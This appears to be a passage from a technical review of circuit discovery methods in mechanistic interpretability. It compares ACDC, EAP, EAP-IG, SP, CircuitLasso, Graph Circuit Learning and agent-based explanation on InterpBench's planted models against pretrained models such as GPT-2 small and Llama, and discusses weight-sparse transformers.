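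A small example shows why averaging can help. Suppose an edge feeds a unit that outputs 0 for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged. The unit's input is −1 on the base and 3 on the source, so the swap raises its output from 0 to 3. The slope at −1 is 0, so EAP estimates no effect. Along the path from −1 to 3, the slope is 0 for a quarter of the way and 1 for the rest, which averages to 0.75. Multiplying this by the input change of 4 gives the correct effect of 3.

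Node-level SP doesn't choose edges, so Gupta and colleagues count an edge as found if the method keeps both of its nodes. This puts node-level SP at a disadvantage. In the toy network, even a perfect node mask selects all six edges, three of them wrongly, because it keeps both M and A. The disadvantage is smaller in a larger network. If the same chain were in the 54-edge network, a perfect node mask would wrongly select three of the 51 false edges and score about 0.97.

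### The 2024 ranking

Gupta and colleagues ran all five methods on their 16 main RASP-based models. They compared the edge AUROCs with a significance test and the effect size A₁₂, which is the probability that a randomly chosen score from the first method is higher than a randomly chosen score from the second. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and they counted values above 0.71 as large effects.

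| Comparison | p-value | A₁₂ |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC and EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| ACDC and node-level SP | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| ACDC and edge-level SP | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| ACDC and EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |
| EAP-IG and EAP | 0.0006 | 0.889 |
| EAP-IG and edge-level SP | 0.308 | 0.514 |
| Node-level SP and EAP | 0.0002 | 0.844 |

ACDC clearly beats node-level SP and plain EAP. An earlier evaluation, which relied on circuits found by hand, rated ACDC and SP about equally good, so the models with planted circuits revealed a difference between the two methods that the hand-found circuits could not.

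The results for edge-level SP are less clear. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is significantly better, but an A₁₂ of 0.541 is below their cutoff for a small effect. An effect this small could be significant here only if the test compared the methods task by task. They name an unpaired test, but that would give a p-value of about 0.7 for this effect size with 16 scores per method. The smallest p-value they report for any pair, 0.000031, is also the minimum for a two-sided paired test on 16 tasks (2 divided by 2¹⁶). ACDC therefore probably has a small but fairly consistent lead over edge-level SP, though the lead would not be significant after a standard correction for ten comparisons.

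A test on 16 tasks can easily miss a modest difference, so the p-value of 0.099 is weaker evidence that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks than Gupta and colleagues take it to be. But the A₁₂ of 0.555 does suggest that any difference is small. In Case 33, which labels each token's length as odd or even, every method except plain EAP beats ACDC, and nobody has explained why.

The comparison may favour ACDC slightly, because it tests edges with interventions much like the swaps that SIIT trains on.

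### Does plain EAP fail, or do the models make it fail?

ACDC doesn't need gradients, while EAP and SP do. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the very small gradients of their SIIT models could explain why EAP and SP did worse.

Small gradients alone can't explain a low AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If further training makes the network more confident and shrinks every gradient on an input by a factor of 24, all the EAP scores for that input shrink by the same factor and their ranking stays the same. The ranking changes only if the shrinkage is uneven. It can differ between edges, as with the unit whose slope is 0 on the base. It can also differ between inputs, in which case the few inputs on which the network is least confident dominate the average score.

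EAP-IG also uses gradients and did well on the same models, so gradients contain the information needed to find the circuit. The likely problem with EAP is that it measures them only at the base input, where a fully trained network's gradients can be close to zero.

Later results partly support this. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) reran both methods on the same 16 models. EAP made more errors than EAP-IG on nine tasks and the same number on seven. But Tan and colleagues tested a different set of 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench, and when they used every possible threshold, EAP reached a median AUROC of 0.960 and EAP-IG reached 0.975. They also used validation data to decide whether to rank edges by raw scores or absolute values, so the choice of models may not be the only reason EAP did better than in the earlier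 tests.

EAP's poor result in 2024 is therefore weak evidence against using it on other networks. InterpBench's tables list Case 19, which removes consecutive duplicates, in both the main batch and the later one, whose training stopped at 99.9%. Running EAP on both versions would help show whether the stricter training caused the poor result.

### One planted model in a benchmark of pretrained ones

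The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB*, compares circuit discovery methods mainly on pretrained language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Nobody knows the true circuits of these models, so the benchmark scores a circuit by how well it preserves behaviour. With m as the gap between the model's scores for two competing answers, it defines

```
faithfulness = ( m(circuit) − m(nothing) ) / ( m(whole model) − m(nothing) )
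```

where "nothing" means a model with every component ablated. A circuit that restores half the gap has a faithfulness of 0.5. The benchmark measures this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. One of its two scores is the area under the resulting curve, and the other is the area between the curve and 1.

InterpBench plays only a small part in *MIB*, which uses none of the released InterpBench models and trains just one of its own, for the indirect-object task. *MIB* reports edge AUROC for this model because its circuit is known. *MIB*'s main finding on circuits is that attribution methods (the family that includes EAP) and mask-learning methods do best. This finding therefore rests mostly on behaviour in pretrained models.

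In Tan and colleagues' tests, node-level SP found circuits that preserved behaviour better than those found by their own method, but it was worse at identifying the planted edges.

### Finding circuits without interventions

Yin and colleagues' method, CircuitLasso, looks for circuits by regression. It records the network's activations on the base and source inputs, averages them over token positions, and predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components:

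```
minimise  ‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute values in A)
```

X contains the activations, and A contains the regression weights, which may only run from earlier components to later ones. The second term pushes most weights to zero, and the weights that remain indicate the edges. The method needs no swaps and no gradients from the network.

Yin and colleagues scored a single circuit per method by its structural Hamming distance, the number of true edges it misses plus the number of false edges it adds. They used the 16 main tasks and the indirect-object task. The table also includes a baseline, calculated from their edge counts, for a method that returns no edges.

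| Method | Errors per task, all 17 | Errors per task, 16 main | Missed edges | Added edges | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 3.08 | 2.23 | 0.85 | 33.7 |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 2.19 | 1.65 | 0.54 | 49.1 |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 2.34 | 1.90 | 0.44 | 16.3 |
| No edges | – | 3.31 | 3.31 | 0 | – |

CircuitLasso matches EAP-IG exactly on 11 of the 16 main tasks, in a third of the time. Of the other five, it ties on average on one and averages up to one more error on each of the other four. A non-linear version makes slightly fewer errors (2.84 across all 17 tasks) but takes 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

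Most of each method's errors are missed edges, at 72% for EAP, 75% for EAP-IG and 81% for CircuitLasso. A baseline that returns no edges averages only 3.31 errors per task, because nine of the 16 circuits have just two edges, so the methods have little room to improve on it. The baseline would make fewer errors than any of the three methods on Case 13, where none of them finds a true edge, and on Case 21.

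In all nine two-edge circuits, EAP-IG finds one edge and misses the other. Such a regular pattern looks like a mismatch between the answer key and the edges the method can return, rather than nine separate mistakes. Yin and colleagues don't discuss this, but anyone who reuses the scores should check which edge is missing.

### Training a network to find circuits

The methods so far start from scratch on each model. Tan and colleagues' Graph Circuit Learning instead trains one graph neural network on many planted models whose circuits are known, then applies it to new models. For each edge, the network receives the sending node's activations on the base and the source, their contributions to the receiving node, and the gradients at both ends.

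The network then passes messages, which means that it updates its description of each edge using the descriptions of edges that lead into it or out of it. Tan and colleagues motivate this by pointing out that the effects of two edges don't always add up:

```
interaction = effect of both − effect of the first − effect of the second
```

Spare nodes that can replace each other are an example. In the earlier network, swapping B or C alone changed nothing, but swapping both changed the output from 5 to −4, so the interaction is −9.

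Tan and colleagues combined 84 InterpBench models with their own eight and removed duplicates. They split the rest into 25 models for training and 16 for testing, keeping related programs and circuits on the same side. They tried 46 configurations and chose one by cross-validation on the training models. They also adapted PGExplainer, a method for explaining graph neural networks. Their version trains a small network for each model to produce an edge mask that preserves the model's output, and it needs the planted circuits only to choose its settings.

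| Method | Median AUROC, ten sizes | Median AUROC, all thresholds | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Circuit Learning | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| The same without message passing | 0.926 | 0.858 | 0.381 | 0.300 |
| Adapted PGExplainer | 0.950 | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| ACDC | Below 0.946 | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | Above 0.950 | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | Below 0.946 | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
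| Edge-level SP | Below 0.946 | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Node-level SP | Below 0.946 | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

Precision is the share of selected edges that are correct, and recall is the share of correct edges that the method selects. The reported figures are medians for circuits no larger than the planted one.

The first column uses the ten circuit sizes from *MIB*. There, Graph Circuit Learning is competitive with the older methods, though EAP-IG does better. In the second column, which uses all thresholds, EAP-IG, ACDC and even plain EAP do better than Graph Circuit Learning. The second column isn't a perfectly fair comparison either, because ACDC and SP have only 16 settings each and cross-validation picked a different configuration of Graph Circuit Learning for it.

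Message passing probably helps, but the gain from 0.926 to 0.946 is modest. Each median varies by about 0.014 between training runs with different seeds. Tan and colleagues ran eight such comparisons with this type of graph, and message passing raised the median in six, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in one.

### What a score of 0.95 still distinguishes

A high AUROC is easier to reach when the circuit is a small part of the network. Suppose a network has five true edges and 100 false ones, and a method ranks five false edges first, then the five true ones, then the other 95 false ones. Each true edge ranks above 95 of the 100 false edges, so the AUROC is 0.95, but taking the method's top five edges as the circuit would give only false edges.

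Something similar, though less extreme, happens in practice. The median planted circuit in Tan and colleagues' test set contains 5.7% of the network's edges. Graph Circuit Learning has a median AUROC of 0.946 on this test set, but when it is limited to the number of edges in the planted circuit, about half of the edges it returns are wrong.

On the simplest tasks, a method can reach this level without looking at the network. In the two-layer network with 54 edges, six edges connect only the input, the two MLP layers and the output. A rule could always rank these six equally, above all the others. If the circuit is a single MLP layer, its two edges are among the six. Each ranks above 48 of the 52 false edges and ties with the other four. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (48 + 2)/52, or 0.96. At least 41 of the 84 circuits that Khan and colleagues labelled contain no attention head, so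 this rule would do well on much of the benchmark. The rule should do worse on Tan and colleagues' test circuits, which are more varied, but a comparison that omits it can't show how much a method has learned from the network.

Differences of one or two hundredths between medians near 0.95 therefore mean little, especially since changing the thresholds moves PGExplainer from 0.950 to 0.887. The methods differ more clearly in precision and recall at the true circuit size, and on the hardest tasks. Graph Circuit Learning, for example, scores below 0.841 on a quarter of its test cases.

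### Finding the circuit or recognising SIIT

A method trained on planted models might learn to recognise what SIIT does to a network instead of what makes an edge part of a circuit. The strictness loss pushes nodes outside the circuit towards constant outputs. Graph Circuit Learning receives each sending node's activations on both the base and the source, so it could learn to exclude an edge whenever these activations are nearly equal. In a natural network, a node's activations may vary with the input for reasons unrelated to the task, and this rule would select too many edges.

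Tan and colleagues' split keeps similar programs and circuits apart, but it doesn't protect against this because SIIT produced every model on both sides. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to planted models and leave larger, real-world models to future work.

The risk also applies to methods that don't learn from labels. CircuitLasso looks for components whose activations predict those of later ones, which a component with constant output cannot do. SIIT may therefore remove many of the misleading correlations that would be present for CircuitLasso in a natural network.

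A simple first check is to rank edges only by how much the sending node's output changes between base and source. If this scores about as well as a more sophisticated method, the benchmark can't show that the method does anything more. A stronger test would be to train Graph Circuit Learning on SIIT models and apply it to compiled models after rotating their residual streams. Compiled models also have known circuits, but those circuits weren't produced by SIIT. Compiled models differ from trained ones in many other ways, so a failure would be hard to interpret, but a success would be good evidence that the method had learned more than how to recognize traces of SIIT training.

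## How far the models are from pretrained language models

A method that finds planted circuits for the right reasons may still fail on a language model, which is larger, does many things at once and has circuits that are less sharply separated. The indirect-object task shows the difference best, because InterpBench has a planted model for it and researchers have also studied it in GPT-2 small.

### Size and node effects

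| | Planted model | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 6 | 12 |
| Attention heads per layer | 4 | 12 |
| Width of the residual stream | 64 | 768 |
| Dimensions per head | 16 | 64 |
| Heads and MLP layers in total | 30 | 156 |
| Possible connections | 460 | 11,611 |
| Weights in heads and MLP layers | 0.3 million | 85 million |

The last three rows are calculated from the first four. The calculation treats each head as one node, includes connections from the input and to the output, and assumes that the planted model's MLP layers are four times as wide as its residual stream, as in the rest of InterpBench.

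GPT-2 small has 288 times as many of these weights as the planted model. The gap is even larger within InterpBench, where the indirect-object model has 768 times as many as the network that doubles each number. Size is the easiest difference to reduce, because only the computation needed for training limits SIIT to small networks.

Swapping nodes one at a time shows a more important difference. Gupta and colleagues measured how often this changes each model's answer:

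| | Planted model | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit nodes, lower quartile | 86% | 0.8% |
| Circuit nodes, median | 99% | 1.4% |
| Circuit nodes, upper quartile | 100% | 2.4% |
| Outside nodes, median | 0% | 0.8% |

In the planted model, any cutoff on node effects between 0.1% and 48% identifies the circuit perfectly. No cutoff does this in GPT-2 small, where about a quarter of the circuit nodes have effects of 0.8% or less, as nodes outside the circuit typically do.

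The separation in GPT-2 small may be better than these figures suggest, because the node effect also counts answers that the model would have got wrong without a swap. The middle half of the nodes outside the circuit have effects of 0.7% or 0.8%, which would make sense if GPT-2 small gets about 0.7% of the prompts wrong anyway. Subtracting that from the averages given earlier, 2.8% inside the circuit and 0.9% outside it, would leave about 2.1% and 0.2%, a ratio of ten to one instead of three to one. The circuit nodes would still have far weaker effects than those in the planted model.

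The size of the nodes may explain part of the remaining gap. Each component of the planted algorithm has a whole layer to itself, while most of the GPT-2 figures are for single heads. Swapping four heads together should usually have a larger effect than swapping one.

### Why a clean split is unnatural

Ordinary training rewards correct predictions regardless of which nodes produce them. If a head outside the main circuit slightly improves the answer, ordinary training tends to keep its contribution, whereas the strictness loss removes it. A head in GPT-2 small also has to help predict all kinds of text, so its output varies with the input even when it has little to do with choosing a name.

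Natural networks also contain backups. Khan and colleagues studied a circuit in Llama-3-8B, a pretrained language model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 heads. The model adds three numbers in prompts such as "12+7+30=", and several heads carry the third number to the last position, where the answer has to appear. Khan and colleagues set the output of these heads at that position to zero:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
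|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Third head only | 100% |
| Second head only | 98.0% |
| First head only | 74.7% |
| First and second | 41.4% |
| All three | 12.1% |

Removing only the second head has little effect, and removing only the third has none. But each becomes important once the heads before it are removed. A method that tests one node at a time would classify the third head as irrelevant.

IIT discourages a model from carrying the same value in two nodes. Swapping a planted node has to change the answer exactly as it would in the algorithm, which is difficult if a second node still carries the old value.

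Some nodes in natural networks do have strong effects. Removing the head that carries the first number lowers Llama's accuracy to 19.2%, and swapping GPT-2 small's first MLP layer changes almost every answer. The planted model is unnatural because so few of its nodes have effects between strong and negligible, so a method that handles backup nodes and weak contributors badly can still get a perfect score on it.

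### The same agents on both kinds of model

Khan and colleagues also ran one procedure on both planted and natural circuits. In their system, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), an AI agent receives the location of a circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. It then explains the circuit one component at a time:

1. It writes and runs code to inspect the component's activations or attention pattern.
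2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the component does.
3. It designs and runs an intervention to test the hypothesis. If the result refutes the hypothesis, it returns to the second step, with at most three hypotheses per component.

At the end, the agent labels each component with a role, briefly describes it and states what task the whole circuit performs.

For the planted circuits, two language models graded each description as correct, partly correct or wrong, and the lower grade counted. For the Llama circuit, which has ten components, three people graded the descriptions and the majority grade counted. The description scores below give half credit for a partly correct description. The Llama scores are calculated from the published grades.

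| Model behind the agent | Labels, planted | Tasks, planted | Descriptions, planted | Descriptions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 0.58 | 0.90 (8 correct, 2 partly) |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 0.46 | 0.75 (6 correct, 3 partly) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 0.59 | 0.20 (1 correct, 2 partly) |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 0.25 | Not tested |

Choosing one of five labels is easier than writing a correct description. Qwen got 67% of the labels right with a description score of only 0.25. So the similar scores of 79% on labels and eight out of ten on descriptions don't show that performance carried over almost unchanged.

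On the description scale, Claude and GPT-5.4 did better on the natural circuit than on the planted ones. The human grades may have been more lenient than the lower of two automatic grades. The components also differed. Seven of the ten in Llama are attention heads, whose attention patterns show where their information comes from. For example, the head that carries the first number puts 98% of its attention on that number. Most of the planted components are MLP layers, which have no attention patterns.

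Gemini scored best on tasks and descriptions for the planted circuits, but got seven of the ten Llama components wrong. Khan and colleagues explain that it often mistook signals that correlate with the answer for causes. They had deliberately included four components that look important but aren't needed. One of these, the last MLP layer, gives the strongest signal of any MLP layer under the logit lens, which reads a component's output as if it were the model's final output. Yet removing this layer only lowers accuracy from 100% to 99%.

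Almost every listed component in a planted circuit matters because training made it matter, so an agent that assumes they all matter loses little accuracy. This can't fully explain Gemini's result, since at least three of its seven errors involved components other than those four.

Khan and colleagues also ran the agents on the planted circuits without the validation step. Gemini still identified 69% of the tasks and Claude 65%. The agents can therefore score fairly well on planted circuits without causal testing, although both did better with it.

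This case study shows that the procedure can produce good explanations of a natural circuit, and that the best agent on planted circuits can be the worst on a natural one. But one case isn't enough to estimate how often either happens. Even if we treat the ten components as independent, eight correct descriptions are compatible with a true success rate from 44% to 97%. The difference between Claude's eight and GPT-5.4's six could easily be chance, though the difference between eight and one probably isn't.

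The answer key for Llama is also weaker than the one for planted circuits. The correct descriptions of planted circuits come from the source code, whereas Khan and colleagues worked out the roles in Llama with their own ablations and swaps, the same kinds of experiment the agents ran. A high score on Llama shows that an agent reached the same conclusions as the researchers, but both could have missed the same thing. The agents also didn't have to find the circuit, because earlier researchers had already located most of it.

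### Does failure on a planted model rule a method out?

Gupta and colleagues make a worst-case argument that a method which fails on InterpBench will also fail on large models. This treats InterpBench as the easiest case. Its indirect-object model has 30 nodes, most of its other models have fewer, and the split between nodes inside and outside the circuit is clean. If a method misses a node that changes the answer 99% of the time, it will probably also miss one that changes it 2% of the time.

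However, the argument holds only if language models are harder in all the ways that matter to the method, and for some methods they are easier in at least one of them.

Sparse autoencoders, for example, need many features. They learn a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active on any input. On frac_prevs, an autoencoder with hundreds of entries might split the mark for "x" into "x in first place", "x in second place" and so on, because there is little else to represent. This would count as a failure, but we would learn little from it about how the autoencoder handles the thousands of features in a language model. InterpBench therefore isn't a worst-case test for every method.

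Other methods need usable gradients. Plain edge attribution patching did badly on InterpBench, while attribution methods did well on the pretrained models in MIB. This is a good reason not to discard a gradient method because of InterpBench alone, though it isn't a clear counterexample because the two benchmarks score different things. The HyVE results are another reason for caution, since two of the three agents described the natural components better than the planted ones.

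An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 90% of the methods that work on language models pass a test on planted models, and so do 50% of the methods that don't work:

| | Working methods | Other methods | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 90% | 50% | 1.8 in favour |
| Fail | 10% | 50% | 5 against |

A failure is then much stronger evidence than a pass, as Gupta and colleagues assume. But if small gradients or a lack of features made another 30% of the working methods fail, the ratio for a failure would drop from 5 to 50/40, or 1.25, and the test would be almost uninformative. Researchers should find out why a method failed before rejecting it. If the cause doesn't apply to language models, the failure doesn't count against using the method on them.

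With any planted model, researchers also have to ask whether a network would ever learn that algorithm by itself.

These doubts limit how far anyone should optimise for the InterpBench score. If developers try many changes to a circuit discovery method and keep whatever raises the score, the method may get better at exploiting the quirks of SIIT. More realistic planted models would reduce this risk, and researchers could check whether the ranking of methods changes as the models become more realistic.

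### Strengthening a circuit inside a pretrained model

Researchers could plant a circuit in a language model instead of making planted models more like language models. Anders and Garriga-Alonso proposed this in 2024 as an open question, asking whether SIIT or another technique could fine-tune GPT-2 small so that nearly 100% of the indirect-object computation happens in the published circuit, rather than just most of it.

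Part of this is known to work, since the original IIT experiments trained a simple algorithm into BERT. They had no strictness loss, though, and adding one to GPT-2 small would raise several problems:

- Several heads share each step of the algorithm, so the alignment map would have to assign each step to a group of heads and swap the group together.
- The heads outside the circuit are needed for other text, so the strictness loss should apply only to indirect-object prompts. Another loss could keep the predictions on ordinary text close to those of the original model, as Vergara-Browne and Soto did with GPT-2-large.
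- A strictness loss on the first MLP layer, which the published circuit leaves out, would push the model to stop using a layer that it relies on almost completely. Researchers would have to add the layer to the circuit or exempt it from the loss.

The resulting model would have a real vocabulary, many features and many other abilities, so it would avoid the main objections to the worst-case argument. But the answer key would describe the fine-tuned model, not the original GPT-2 small. If the training succeeded completely, it would also bring back the unnaturally clean split.

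Researchers could use this by saving the model at several points during fine-tuning, for example when the average circuit node changes the answer in 10%, 50% and 90% of cases. Testing a method on each version would show how strong a circuit has to be for the method to find it. The answer key would be least certain for the earliest versions, which are also the most natural.

### Weight-sparse transformers

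Researchers can also let training choose the algorithm and make the result easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few places.

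They then took 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one well with every other node fixed at its average value. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicts code equally well. They are also much more detailed than InterpBench's answer keys, because each node is a single neuron or channel instead of a whole head or MLP layer.

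One of the circuits resembles frac_prevs. The circuit determines whether a list should end with "]" or, if it is nested inside another list, "]]". The model marks every opening bracket, and an attention head averages the marks over all the tokens so far. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

This explanation predicts that the model will mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15, a flat list has one opening bracket and a nested list has two. After ten tokens, the averages are 0.1 and 0.2, and the model gets both right. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, so the model should treat it as flat. Gao and colleagues tested longer lists and found that the full model does fail in this way, as do dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction about new inputs is strong evidence for the explanation,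 of a kind that swaps on familiar inputs can't provide.

Even so, these circuits can't replace a planted answer key. Gao and colleagues found them with their own pruning method, so scoring another method against them would mean comparing two methods' outputs. The hand-found circuit in GPT-2 small has the same problem, though smaller circuits are easier to check. They examined three by hand, which took about a day each, and they say that setting the other nodes to their average values is not a perfect test of whether a circuit is right.

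Most of a sparse model also remains unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, 2026) tried to describe when each weight matters. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it didn't.

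Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.002, recovering 80% of the effect. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply reduces the increase to 0.009, recovering 10%. The rule's score is 0.8, the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1. To pass, a rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all positions. In the strictest test, it also had to pass reliably on ten pieces of new text.

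| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Second sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense version of the second model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense, pretrained) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to samples of non-zero weights in MLP layers. Sparse training helps, but 85% of the sampled weights in the better model still have no reliable short description. Nearly all of Pythia's passing rules failed on new text, which shows that judging explanations on the text that produced them is misleading.

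Weight-sparse models are not typical language models either. Their weight histograms would look more like those of compiled models, because up to 99.9% of their weights are zero. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and say it is still difficult to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. They have therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of the opening quotation mark and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second test, on colons after Python statements, had a weaker effect.

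| Route | Who chooses the algorithm | Training data | Least natural feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterpBench | Researchers | Small artificial tasks | Clean split between circuit and other nodes |
| SIIT on GPT-2 small (proposed) | Researchers, following a circuit they found | Ordinary text and one task | A circuit made stronger than training left it |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Gradient descent | Python code | Almost all weights are zero |

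Researchers could combine the first and last routes by planting algorithms that weight-sparse models have learned. A simplified version of the bracket circuit needs only one more line than frac_prevs:

```
is_open  = (tokens == "[")
prevs    = select(indices, indices, <=)
depth    = aggregate(prevs, is_open)
nested   = (depth > cutoff)
```

A network trained with SIIT to follow this program would have a known circuit. Its algorithm would also be one that gradient descent has found by itself on real code, which answers the objection that only a programmer would think of it. The network would still be small and have a clean split.
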